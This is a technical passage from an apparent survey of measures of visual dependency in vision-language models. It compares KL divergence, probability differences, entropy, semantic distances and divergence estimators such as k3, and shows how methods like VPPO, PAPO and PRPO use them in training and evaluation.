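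### Weighting tokens in training

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model answers the same question several times, and a program checks each final answer. The training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. It usually gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame, so an angle the model read off a diagram counts no more than the word "the".

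*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL divergence to distribute the credit differently. Its method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO), defines visual dependency at each token as the divergence of the distribution for the real image from the distribution for a copy with about half of the image blacked out in small random patches. The paper calls this divergence the "information gain" from the image.

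They first measured it in answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B to mathematics problems that rely heavily on diagrams. Most tokens had a very low dependency. The small minority with a high dependency were mainly numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives. The mean over a whole answer was typically around 0.09 nats. An answer would have that mean if one token in 27 shifted as much as in the blue-orange example and the rest did not shift.

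VPPO uses the scores in two ways:

- Within each answer, the model learns only from the 40% of tokens with the highest dependency.
- Answers with a higher mean dependency have a larger effect on training.

The second rule increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one when the answer depended heavily on the image, so VPPO does not reward visual dependency for its own sake.

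Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and averaged each model's accuracy over eight benchmarks of mathematics, logic and other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, compared with 55.0% for DAPO, the standard method they built on. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for DAPO. Running the model a second time, on the damaged image, lengthened training by about 10%, from 15.5 to 17 hours for the smaller model. DAPO still scored 55.0% when it was given the same 17 hours.

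The smaller model scored 57.1% with only the first rule in use, but 54.8% when it learned from a random 40% of tokens instead. This shows that the dependency score picks out useful tokens, but not that they all report what is in the image. Few tokens have a high dependency, so a 40% quota has to include many with a low one. In an example answer, the selected tokens include "Since" and "Therefore" as well as an angle of 25 degrees. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure captures the structure of the argument, but the size of the quota may also explain it.

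VPPO's code estimates KL divergence with a method that needs less memory than the full sum over the vocabulary. The experiment in which Huang and colleagues found KL divergence better than other measures also used such an estimate. *PEAR* (2026), a later training method, uses an estimator with the same name as VPPO's, but it compares only the probabilities of the word the model wrote.

Ye and colleagues adapted the idea in a training method that removes the image completely instead of damaging it. To keep a few extreme divergences from dominating the training, they replace each divergence $S$ with $\ln(1 + S)$, which turns 2.46 nats into 1.24 and 5.98 into 1.94. They then rescale the values within each answer so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Tokens below 0.4 lose influence, and tokens above it gain influence, up to three times the base weight. A final adjustment keeps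 the total weight for the answer unchanged.

The rescaling discards the absolute level of dependency. The most dependent token in an answer always gets a score of 1, whether its divergence was 5 nats or 0.05, so some tokens will still count as strongly visual in an answer that barely depended on the image.

Ye and colleagues also measured the unscaled divergence in the 3-billion-parameter version of the same model. It was higher on average for words that GPT5 had marked as impossible to infer without the image. In captions, it was higher on average for objects in the photograph than for hallucinated ones. These are differences between averages, so they do not show that a single word's score can identify a hallucination. Shen and colleagues found, with a different measure, that most objects of both kinds depended little on the image.

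The divergence has also been used to test finished models. *To See or To Please* (2026) averages it over the 30% of positions where it is highest to judge whether an answer needed the image.

### Blurring only the relevant region

Replacing or damaging the whole image can show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part it depends on. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) introduced the *Visual Sensitivity Index* (VSI) to test the part that the question is about. VSI is the KL divergence of the next-token distribution for the original image from the distribution for a copy with only that part heavily blurred. For "Is there a spoon in the image?", a parser extracts "spoon", an object detector looks for a matching region, and a third program traces its outline. The calculation uses only the 50 most probable tokens from each distribution.

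Zhang tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: POPE, MMVP (which tests basic visual features) and HallusionBench (which includes illusions and charts). Depending on the model and benchmark, 40 to 97% of questions had a VSI below 0.05 nats. For comparison, Lan and colleagues found that blacking out an object lowered the mean probability of "yes" from 0.93 to 0.77. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, that change would correspond to a divergence of 0.09 nats.

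The models did use the images to some extent. On 200 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had a median VSI of 0.09 nats when the blur covered the relevant region and 2.78 nats when it covered the whole image. The share of questions with a VSI below 0.05 nats fell from 41.5% to 6%.

A low VSI may mean that the model ignored the visual evidence, as Zhang infers, but there are other possible explanations. The model may be able to identify a blurred object from its surroundings, such as a spoon from a table setting. The detector may also have marked the wrong region. About half of POPE's questions are about objects that are not in the image, yet the detector failed to find a region in fewer than 3% of cases. If Zhang's sample had the same balance, the detector must often have marked something other than the object in question, and blurring that region should not change a correct "no".

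The same questions tended to have a low VSI in different models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.40, ranging from 0.32 on HallusionBench to 0.55 on POPE. Zhang concludes that insensitivity depends more on the question and image than on the model. The correlation may also arise partly because every model received the same blurred regions. A region that was irrelevant or very small would lower the VSI of all six models.

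Zhang also tested whether the blur was too weak for the models' image encoders to detect. For 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL had a low VSI, a simple classifier used each encoder's output to tell blurred images from clean ones. It was right 72 to 79% of the time, while the models' most probable token changed on 2 to 11% of the questions. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 between what the encoder represents and what the model uses.

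The size of that gap means little, because a classifier that guessed at random would be right half the time. The gap would still be about 0.4 to 0.5 if the encoders had registered nothing. Detecting a blur is also different from recognising the content that answers the question. The experiment does show that some information about the change reached the encoder's output without changing the answer, but keeping the same answer is sometimes correct.

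VSI mostly did not help to predict wrong answers on the three benchmarks, although it might be expected to if a low VSI means that a model is ignoring the image. Its AUC for detecting errors was between 0.42 and 0.59, close to chance, across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The model's own confidence was the best predictor in 10 combinations. A score that combined VSI with other signals, or regional VSI with whole-image VSI, was best in seven, and whole-image VSI alone was best in one.

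On MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, whole-image VSI worked much better for Qwen2.5-VL-32B than for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The AUC for Qwen was 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science, though these figures come from only 34 and 46 questions. For LLaVA it was 0.29 on mathematics, so LLaVA's wrong answers tended to depend on the image more than its right ones. Zhang suggests that this weaker model's errors came mostly from faulty reasoning, which VSI does not measure, and recommends using VSI alongside other signals.

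## Arguments for and against comparing whole distributions

In Zhang's tests, the KL divergence mostly failed to predict which answers were wrong. Its supporters value it because it detects changes that simpler measures miss and can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. Whether these are advantages depends on what one wants to know about the image.

### Changes among the other words

Suppose a model is naming an animal that is half hidden in long grass:

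| Next token | Q (no image) | P (with image) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| dog | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| fox | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the model writes "cat", the probability difference and the log-probability difference for that word are both 0, although the photograph made "fox" nine times more likely and "dog" nine times less likely. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.88 nats. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute probability differences over all words, is 0.40, so subtracting probabilities also shows the change if every word is included.

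Huang and colleagues use this argument against scoring a token by the change in its own probability. They point out that such a score misses shifts in the probabilities of other tokens, for example when the image reorders the next most likely candidates. The argument's first premise, that a point-wise measure registers only changes in one word's probability, is true by definition. The second is that a measure of visual dependency should also register changes in the probabilities of words the model didn't write.

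That second premise is open to dispute. Without the photograph, the model would have been just as likely to say "cat". A score of 0 is therefore correct as a measure of whether the photograph supported that answer, but misleading as a measure of whether it affected the model's prediction at all.

We can calculate exactly how much of the divergence comes from the other words. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that P and Q give to the written word. Then

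$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \Big[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big] + (1-p)\,D(P_{\text{other}}\,\|\,Q_{\text{other}})$$

where $P_{\text{other}}$ and $Q_{\text{other}}$ are the distributions over the remaining words, rescaled to add up to 1. The bracket depends only on the written word. For "cat" it is zero, and the other words contribute 0.50 × 1.76 = 0.88 nats.

In the blue-orange example, if the model writes "blue", the bracket accounts for 2.38 of the 2.46 nats. The other words contribute little because the model gives them a total probability of only 0.10. A point-wise measure therefore usually misses little when the model is confident in the word it writes, but it can miss much more when many continuations are plausible, such as at the start of a description.

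Some training methods also give up this advantage by estimating the divergence from only the two probabilities of the word the model wrote. *PEAR* does this, and so do Ye and colleagues, who found that summing over the whole vocabulary took too much computation. If the model writes "cat", the estimate is 0.

### Questions with two possible answers

If a model can answer only "yes" or "no", there are no other words whose probabilities could change unnoticed. The probability of "no" is 1 minus the probability of "yes", so one number determines each distribution. The last term of the equation disappears. The KL divergence then depends on the same two probabilities that subtraction uses, and both measures are zero in exactly the same cases.

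On yes/no questions, the KL divergence and the probability difference can rank changes differently. If the image raises "yes" from 0.50 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005 nats. If it raises "yes" from 0.001 to 0.051, the divergence is 0.15 nats, about 30 times as much. The probability difference is 0.05 in both cases. Any advantage of the KL divergence on these questions must come from its scale. The log-probability difference and the logit difference also use logarithms, and they show whether the probability rose or fell, which the divergence does not.

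Even when a question calls for "yes" or "no", models leave some probability for other tokens, such as the first word of a full sentence. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues keep only the answer options and rescale their probabilities, which removes the other tokens and any advantage of covering the whole vocabulary. Results on POPE, where every question has a yes-or-no answer, are therefore weak evidence for or against comparing whole distributions. Open-ended answers would be a better test.

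### Equal confidence and lost confidence

The entropy reduction is another alternative to the KL divergence, and it also uses every word. Ye and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting it.

Ye and colleagues' first reason is that the entropy reduction misses cases like the blue orange, where the model switches from one confident answer to another. This is a good reason not to use it to measure visual dependency. They also write that entropy ignores the "semantic direction" of the shift, but the divergence doesn't show a direction either. If the probabilities were swapped, so that the text alone favoured "blue" and the photograph moved the model to "orange", the divergence would still be 2.46 nats.

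Their second reason is that entropy reduction can be negative, which would complicate weighting tokens in training and could make training unstable.

Several measures besides KL divergence satisfy the reasonable requirement that a training weight never be negative. Jensen–Shannon divergence, total variation and Hellinger distance all do, and they also detect the switch from "orange" to "blue". *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on selecting tokens for training, ranks tokens both by Jensen–Shannon divergence and by the absolute value of the entropy change. Taking the absolute value removes the negative scores, but the blue orange would still score 0.

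The sign that Ye and colleagues want to avoid can also be useful. Compare two invented yes-or-no questions:

| Probability of "yes", without and with the image | KL divergence | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.50 | 0.83 | −0.49 |
| 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The divergence is the same in both rows, although the image makes a nearly certain model completely unsure in the first row and makes it certain in the second. Anyone deciding how far to trust the answer would therefore need the entropy reduction or the probabilities themselves.

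### Help and harm

Researchers can calculate the KL divergence for any image and any prompt because it depends only on P and Q. This is an advantage for long descriptions and chains of reasoning, where nobody has marked the correct word at each step.

But a measure that doesn't use the correct answer can't show whether the image brought the model closer to it. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) tests models on videos overlaid with misleading text. In one example, the model must identify the logo on the back wall of a bowling alley. The correct answer is AMF, but the overlaid text describes a Brunswick logo.

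Suppose a model gives "AMF" and "Brunswick" a probability of 0.50 each without the video. The original video raises "AMF", the correct answer, to 0.95, while the version with the false text raises "Brunswick" to 0.95. The KL divergence is 0.49 nats in both cases, but the log-probability of the correct answer rises by 0.64 with the original video and falls by 2.30 with the altered one.

Models do make this kind of mistake. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites SCAM, a benchmark of real photographs containing misleading text, on which the accuracy of 99 vision-language models dropped by an average of 26%.

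Images without text can also mislead models. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) paired pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a car captioned "an image of a horse", and asked models to report either the picture or the caption. Two models, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision, lost far more accuracy when reporting the caption than when reporting the picture. Only the caption contained the answer to that question, so the picture could only interfere.

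The difference between influence and help matters even more when developers train a model to increase the divergence, because the model can get worse while being rewarded for a larger divergence. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes PAPO, a method that rewards a large KL divergence between the model's outputs for a real image and for a masked copy. Sometimes the model over-optimised this objective and training collapsed, and larger models were more prone to this. The entropy of both outputs rose during the collapse, and adding a term for that entropy prevented it.

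Rezaei and colleagues object that PAPO's objective has no upper limit, and that increasing the divergence on a token where the model misreads the picture reinforces the misreading. They apply their own objective only to attempts that reach the correct final answer. This precaution is sensible, but it makes a correct answer necessary again, and it is incomplete because a model can misread part of a diagram and still reach the right answer.

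Measuring the change in accuracy is the simplest way to find out whether images help across a whole benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measured how much accuracy models gained from receiving the images. The gain ranged from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, to 0.773 on DocVQA. The paper warns that the gain is not an estimate of mutual information, because it depends on the model and on how often guessing succeeds. Images can also influence answers when the gain is near zero, because they may correct some answers and spoil about as many others. The KL divergence could be large for both the corrected and the spoiled answers.

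### Changes of wording

Suppose a model is describing a living room. Without the photograph it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.90 and "couch" 0.10, and with the photograph the probabilities are reversed. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats, about 70% of its value for the blue orange, although the description means the same thing with either word.

KL divergence treats every token as a separate outcome, so it counts a shift in probability between synonyms like any other shift. This is correct for measuring whether the image affected the output, but misleading for measuring whether it affected the meaning of the model's answer about the room.

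Research on language model uncertainty has dealt with the same problem. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) distinguishes answers that use the same symbols from answers that mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that uncertainty over tokens mixes uncertainty about what to say with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

Comparing the meanings of answers requires looking at whole answers, because merging synonyms in the vocabulary would not be enough. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris." and "It's Paris.", which differ from the first word.

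The usual method is to sample several answers, group those with the same meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. If the grouping is right, the divergence between the two distributions over answers splits into two parts:

$$D(\text{answers}) = D(\text{meanings}) + \text{average } D(\text{wordings of the same meaning})$$

The KL divergence between whole answers is the divergence between meanings plus the average divergence between wordings of the same meaning, with each meaning weighted by its probability with the image. For "sofa" and "couch", the divergence between meanings is 0, and all 1.76 nats come from wording. Neither part can be negative, so comparing whole answers can overstate the change in meaning but never understate it.

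Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, apply this grouping to medical images. They sample answers for the original image and for a noisy copy, and an entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then contrast the two distributions over meanings to detect hallucinations. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, give the formula for an earlier version of this score, Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE):

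$$\text{VASE} = H\big(\text{softmax}\big(s_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,(s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}})\big)\big)$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{noisy}}$ are the distributions over meanings, $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha$ is set to 1. A high score indicates a likely hallucination.

Suppose the model gives two possible meanings probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 for the clean image. If adding noise to the image reverses these probabilities, VASE is 0.29 nats. If noise leaves them unchanged, VASE is 0.62 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. The score therefore flags a confident answer as suspicious if the model would give it without a clear view of the image. This would include correct answers such as "orange" for an ordinary orange, where the language prior is right.

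VASE uses subtraction to adjust an uncertainty score and doesn't directly measure how far the image moved the distribution over meanings. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) measures the distance between distributions over meanings, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but it compares different models' answers to the same image. The same calculation could compare one model's answers with and without the image. Jensen–Shannon divergence would suit this better than KL divergence, which becomes infinite if a meaning appears among the sampled answers with the image but not among those without it.

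Comparing meanings takes more computation than comparing tokens. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, VASE worked especially well with about 10 to 15 sampled answers for each version of the image, while a token-level comparison needs only one extra pass through the model.

The grouping can also go wrong. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested existing methods on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence saying the same, which would count a change in wording as a change in meaning. A general-purpose sentence encoder gave 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact, which would hide a real change in meaning. Their own encoder, trained to recognise when two answers state the same fact, raised the average AUC of uncertainty scores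 from 0.68, the result for the strongest existing method, to 0.76.

### Brittle predictions

Divergence may also be high because almost any disturbance of the image would change the predicted token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO* (Perception-Reinforced Policy Optimization), call such tokens brittle. Suppose a model reads "25" from a diagram. Blacking out much of the diagram changes the prediction, but so does noise too faint for a person to see. Li and colleagues argue that giving this token extra weight in training would amplify noise.

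Their remedy is to calculate two divergences for each token. $S$ compares the real image with a heavily masked copy, and $S'$ compares it with a copy that has faint noise added to its pixels. They combine the two in a score called Robust Visual Dependency:

$$\text{RVD} = S \cdot \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{S'}{S + \eta}\Big)$$

The constant $\eta$ keeps the fraction stable when $S$ is close to zero. If $\eta$ is negligible, the formula simplifies to $S - S'$, with negative results set to zero. A token with a divergence of 2.46 nats for the masked copy would score 2.41 if faint noise caused a divergence of 0.05, and 0.46 if it caused one of 2.00.

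Li and colleagues measured both divergences in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematics problems with diagrams. Both were below 0.1 for most tokens. Many tokens with a high $S$ also had a high $S'$, and only a small group had a high $S$ but a low $S'$.

The stable and the brittle tokens were largely the same words: digits, "angle", "triangle" and the letters that label points. Li and colleagues conclude that the second divergence is necessary, because one can't tell from the type of word whether a prediction is stable. But the overlap doesn't show that the brittle tokens are less accurate. They may include small labels that the model reads correctly but that are easily obscured. Comparing how often the model misreads each kind of token would be a more direct test. The second divergence seems to help somewhat in training, since average accuracy was 62.5% with it and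 61.2% without.

Which tokens count as brittle also depends on the strength of the noise. Li and colleagues show that for very faint noise $\delta$,

$$S' \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F\,\delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sharply the prediction responds to small changes in the pixels. Because $\delta$ appears twice, doubling the noise roughly quadruples $S'$, while $S$ stays the same. A token with an $S$ of 1.0 and an $S'$ of 0.3 would score 0.7. With noise twice as strong, $S'$ would be about 1.2 and the score would be zero.

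Rezaei and colleagues include a similar check in their training objective. Besides the damaged picture, they use a copy with mild noise or a small change in brightness, which should leave the answer the same. With $S$ as the divergence for the damaged picture and $S'$ as the divergence for the mildly altered one, their loss is equivalent to

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{(S' - S)/\tau}\big)$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. Training lowers this loss by making $S$ larger than $S'$. Once $S$ is much larger, the loss is close to zero and the model has little to gain from increasing the divergence further. This reduces the problem of a reward without an upper limit.

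A high divergence is correct for a brittle prediction, because the prediction does depend on the image. The objection applies when someone treats the divergence as evidence that the model read the image reliably.

### Which measure suits which question

The arguments favour different measures for different questions:

| Question | Suitable measure | Needs a correct answer? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
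| Did the image support this word? | Probability difference or log-probability difference for the word | No | Misses changes in other words, and the word may still be wrong |
| Did the image help? | Loss-based gain for one answer, change in accuracy for a benchmark | Yes | A result near zero doesn't rule out a strong influence |
| Did the image matter at all? | KL divergence or another distance between P and Q | No | Counts harm, changes of wording and brittle predictions |
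| Did the image make the model more certain? | Entropy reduction | No | Misses a switch between equally confident answers |
| Did the image change what the model claims? | Distance between distributions over meanings | No | Requires many sampled answers and a reliable way to group them |

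## Estimating the divergence and averaging it over an answer

Methods that report a KL divergence can compute different quantities. The exact value at each step of an answer is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but some methods estimate that sum from a single word. Most methods then combine the values for all the steps into one score for the answer, using different rules.

### What the exact value requires

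Computing the divergence exactly requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step, both from a pass through the model with the image and from one with the reference input. The extra pass takes fairly little compute.

The number of probabilities is a bigger problem. Huang and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write up to 2,048 tokens per answer in training. With a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, an answer of that length has about 311 million probabilities per input, or 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. A program can process them in small blocks and keep only the divergence for each step, but this complicates the code. Subtracting the probabilities of the written tokens requires only 2,048 numbers per input.

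Limited access to the model's probabilities can restrict the estimate more than memory does. Suppose an interface returns only the two most probable tokens at each step. For the half-hidden animal, it would return "cat" (0.50) and "fox" (0.45) with the photograph, and "cat" (0.50) and "dog" (0.45) without it. From the second list, we know only that Q gave "fox" at most 0.05, so the divergence is at least 0.88 nats but could be much larger. If Q gave "fox" a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 5.7 nats, and the interface would return the same two lists.

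The probability difference for "fox" must lie between 0.40 and 0.45, so two short lists are nearly enough to calculate it. The log-probability difference has the same problem as the divergence, since it could be anything from 2.20 upwards. After the first token, all these measures also require an interface that accepts the earlier tokens of the answer as fixed text.

*To See or To Please* covers only models with public weights, because its score requires the model's output for the full vocabulary at every step.

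### Estimating from the word the model wrote

Training programs often store only the log probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. This saves computation and memory and keeps the code simpler, according to *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens* (2025), a commentary on John Schulman's 2020 blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. Schulman's post is the usual reference for estimating the divergence from these log probabilities.

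Let $w$ be a token that the model drew from P, and let $r = Q(w)/P(w)$. Programmers use three estimators, known as k1, k2 and k3:

- k1 is $-\ln r$, the log-probability difference. Its average under P is the KL divergence by definition, but single values can be negative.
- k2 is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln r)^2$. It is never negative, but its average generally differs from the divergence.
- k3 is $r - 1 - \ln r$. It is never negative, and its average is the divergence.

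The average of k3 is correct because the extra part, $r - 1$, averages to zero:

$$\sum_w P(w)\left[\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} - 1\right] = \sum_w Q(w) - \sum_w P(w) = 0$$

The k3 estimator can't be negative because $\ln r \le r - 1$, the same inequality that proves the divergence is never negative. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* identifies k3 with the unnormalised KL divergence, which also works for weights that don't sum to 1.

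For the half-hidden animal, the three estimators give these values:

| Word | P | Q | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.05 | 0.45 | −2.20 | 2.41 | 5.80 |
| fox | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 1.31 |
| Average under P | | | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.88 |

So k3 is a point-wise score whose average is a distributional measure. A program would have to average k3 over many words drawn at the same step to get close to 0.88, but in training the model writes only one word at each step. Half the time that word is "cat" and the score is 0. The highest score goes to "dog", which the photograph made nine times *less* likely, so a high k3 doesn't show that the image supported the word.

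The k2 estimate can be too low or too high. According to *Three ways to estimate the KL penalty* (2026), k2 is close to the divergence only when the two distributions are similar, and too low when they are not. It is too low for the earlier traffic light example, where it averages 0.26 nats and the divergence is 0.69, but it is too high for the animal.

### When k3 is unreliable

Programmers like k3 because its values usually vary little from one draw to the next. If an image raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.55, the standard deviation is 0.10 for k1 and 0.0007 for k3. For the animal, it is 1.28 for k1 and 1.30 for k3, so k3 has no advantage. Programmers usually use these estimators to check that a model in training stays close to an earlier version of itself, where the two distributions are similar. But in the picture test, the most interesting tokens are those where P and Q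 differ a lot.

The average of k3 can also depend on words that the model almost never writes. In the traffic light example, the photograph raises "red" from 0.50 to 0.999 and leaves "green" with 0.001. The model writes "red" 999 times in 1,000, with a k3 of 0.19, and "green" once, with a k3 of 493. The average is 0.69 nats, which is the correct divergence, but most of it comes from the single "green". k1 is the better choice here because it gives 0.69 whenever the model writes "red".

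Common programming choices remove these rare, very high values. verl, an open-source library for training language models, caps k3 at 10, which would lower the traffic light average to 0.20. Huang and colleagues had the model sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. The model would then never write "green", and the estimate would always be 0.19.

The model must also have drawn the tokens from P. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3_kl_token_estimate*, the estimate is unbiased only under this condition. For tokens from any other source, the result is still not negative, but it estimates neither the divergence of P from Q nor that of Q from P. This rules out applying k3 to reference answers from a dataset or to answers from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

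### What two training methods compute

Huang and colleagues define visual dependency in VPPO as a divergence between complete distributions, and their step-by-step algorithm stores a distribution for every step. According to their implementation details, however, they save memory by estimating the divergence with "low_var_kl", a function from the EasyR1 training framework.

In verl, "low_var_kl" is k3, calculated from one log probability per token under each input. verl also lists a "full" option for the whole vocabulary, but choosing it only produces an error. *PEAR*'s estimator of the same name also uses only the word actually written. VPPO probably does too, but Huang and colleagues' description doesn't settle this, because EasyR1's function could differ from verl's and *PEAR*'s.

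If VPPO does use k3, its token scores cover the whole vocabulary only on average. The token "cat" would score 0, although Huang and colleagues criticise point-wise measures for missing this kind of change. Their experiment comparing KL divergence with the drop in the written token's probability would also be comparing two formulas applied to the same two probabilities, so it would provide no evidence about the value of including other words.

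Errors in the token scores would do less harm to the mean over an answer, which VPPO uses to weight each answer, because scores that are too high and too low partly cancel out over hundreds of tokens. This averaging doesn't help when choosing which individual tokens to learn from.

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* raises a different problem. For the divergence that PAPO rewards, the printed formula is $r - \ln r - 1$, which looks like k3, but here $r$ is the probability with the real image divided by the probability with the masked one. This is the inverse of the ratio in k3. With the ratio inverted, "dog" scores 1.31 and "fox" scores 5.80, and the average is 2.68 nats instead of 0.88. In general, the average is

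$$\sum_w \frac{P(w)^2}{Q(w)} - 1 - D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The part before the last term is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is much more sensitive than KL divergence to words that the image makes many times more likely. If Q gave "fox" a probability of 0.0005, the log-probability difference would be 6.8, while the printed formula would give 892. Rewarding a quantity this sensitive could make PAPO's training collapses more likely.

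PAPO's training code may use the ratio the right way round, in which case the average would be the KL divergence. The printed formula also doesn't show clearly whether the ratio applies to each token or to the whole answer. Each of these versions uses only the probabilities of what the model wrote, so a single value is a point-wise score.

### From ten tokens to one score

Suppose a model answers the question about the blue orange with "The colour of the orange in this picture is blue", and each word is one token. "Blue" has a divergence of 2.46 nats, and the other nine tokens have 0.01 each. The table compares this answer with another ten-token answer in which the image affects every token equally:

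| Rule | One token at 2.46, nine at 0.01 | Ten tokens at 0.255 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.55 | 2.55 |
| Mean | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Mean of the highest 30% | 0.83 | 0.255 |
| Highest value | 2.46 | 0.255 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.01 | 0.255 |

The mean can't distinguish the two answers. It also depends on how much the model writes around the important word. If the model had answered only "Blue", the mean would have been 2.46 nats, almost ten times as high, although the model would have read the same colour from the same photograph. Adding ten tokens at 0.01 nats each to the original answer would lower its mean to 0.13 nats.

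This affects how VPPO weights answers. If two solutions take the same angle from a diagram, the one with more algebra afterward will tend to have the lower mean divergence. The effect is limited because even the answer with the lowest mean in a batch keeps 90% of its normal weight.

The sum measures the total evidence in the answer about whether the model received the image, and it doesn't shrink when the model adds words unrelated to the image. But it tends to grow with length because many small values add up, so a long description can have a higher sum than a short answer that depends entirely on the image.

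### Keeping only the highest or lowest values

*To See or To Please* defines its Visual Necessity Score as the mean divergence over the 30% of positions where divergence is highest. According to the paper, the image's influence comes early in an answer, so a mean over all positions would dilute it with later words. In tests of seven models with a black image as the reference, divergence peaked at token 11 on average, in answers that averaged 37 tokens.

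The better argument for this rule is that only a few tokens depend strongly on the image, as Huang and colleagues found in mathematics answers. An early peak is a weak argument because the rule ignores the order of the tokens.

The rule reduces dilution but does not remove it. In a 37-token answer, the highest 30% is 11 tokens. If one of them has a divergence of 2.46 nats and the other ten have 0.01, the score is 0.23 nats. The score also averages more tokens for models that write longer answers. Answers from Phi-3.5-Vision averaged 16 tokens, so the score would use about 5, while answers from Qwen2.5-VL-72B averaged 58, so it would use about 17. A single important word therefore raises the score more for the model with shorter answers.

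Keeping only the highest values also works badly with sampled estimates. Suppose ten steps are all like the half-hidden animal, each with a true divergence of 0.88 nats. The average of the highest 30% would be 0.88 with exact values, but about 2.0 on average with one k3 value per step, because the highest values come from steps where the estimate happened to be high. The Visual Necessity Score avoids this by using the full distributions.

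The sign-language study used the opposite rule, usually keeping only the least reliable tenth of the words. This works for finding hallucinations, because one invented word can spoil a translation that otherwise follows the video. With divergences, the rule would score almost every fluent sentence near zero unless the grammatical words were removed first.

VPPO also needs a rule for how sharply to separate high-scoring tokens from the rest. Huang and colleagues compared learning only from the top 40% of tokens with a softer rule that gives every token a weight between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.4. Average accuracy was 57.5% with the top-40% rule and 56.2% with the softer one. In the ten-token answer, both rules give at least three quarters of the total weight to tokens other than "blue", because the weights add up to 4 and no token can have more than 1.

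## Choosing the input that stands for "no image"

Every measure of visual dependency compares P with Q, so its value depends on the reference input that produces Q. Suppose the model guesses that the orange is orange when it receives a black picture. The photograph of the blue orange then has a large effect compared with the black picture, but its effect compared with a blurred copy may be close to zero, because the orange is still blue in the blurred copy.

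### What each input removes

| Reference input | What it removes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No image tokens | The picture and any sign that there was one | The question may still refer to a picture |
| Black or grey picture | All content | The model can detect that the picture is blank |
| Random noise | Fine detail at low strength, nearly everything at high strength | The input is unlike ordinary pictures |
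| Blur | Text, edges and small objects | Colours and the general layout remain |
| Blackened patches | Whatever those patches showed | The other patches may be enough to answer |
| Shuffled patches | The arrangement of the picture | Colours, textures and small shapes remain |
| Unrelated picture | The right content, which other content replaces | The other content may suggest an answer |
| Local edit | Only the region the question is about | A program must find the region, and the surroundings may give the answer away |

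Removing the image tokens is the most literal version of "no image", but it isn't always possible. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests methods for detecting hallucinations from a model's internal signals. These methods need some image representation, so the paper uses a blank picture.

With a partial reference, a low score is ambiguous. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares an answer's probability given the original picture with its probability given a fully blurred one. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability fell by less than 30% on about a quarter of the questions in MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual features. The model may have guessed those answers or read them from the blurred picture.

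The amount of damage to the picture matters as well as the type. Lan and colleagues either blacked out part of each picture or mixed the whole picture with noise. With half the picture black, seven models still answered 85 to 89% of POPE questions correctly. Mixing half picture with half noise reduced accuracy less for six of the seven. At three quarters, noise reduced accuracy more than black did for all seven. Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 80% with three quarters of the picture black and 54% with three quarters noise.

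### A blank picture is also information

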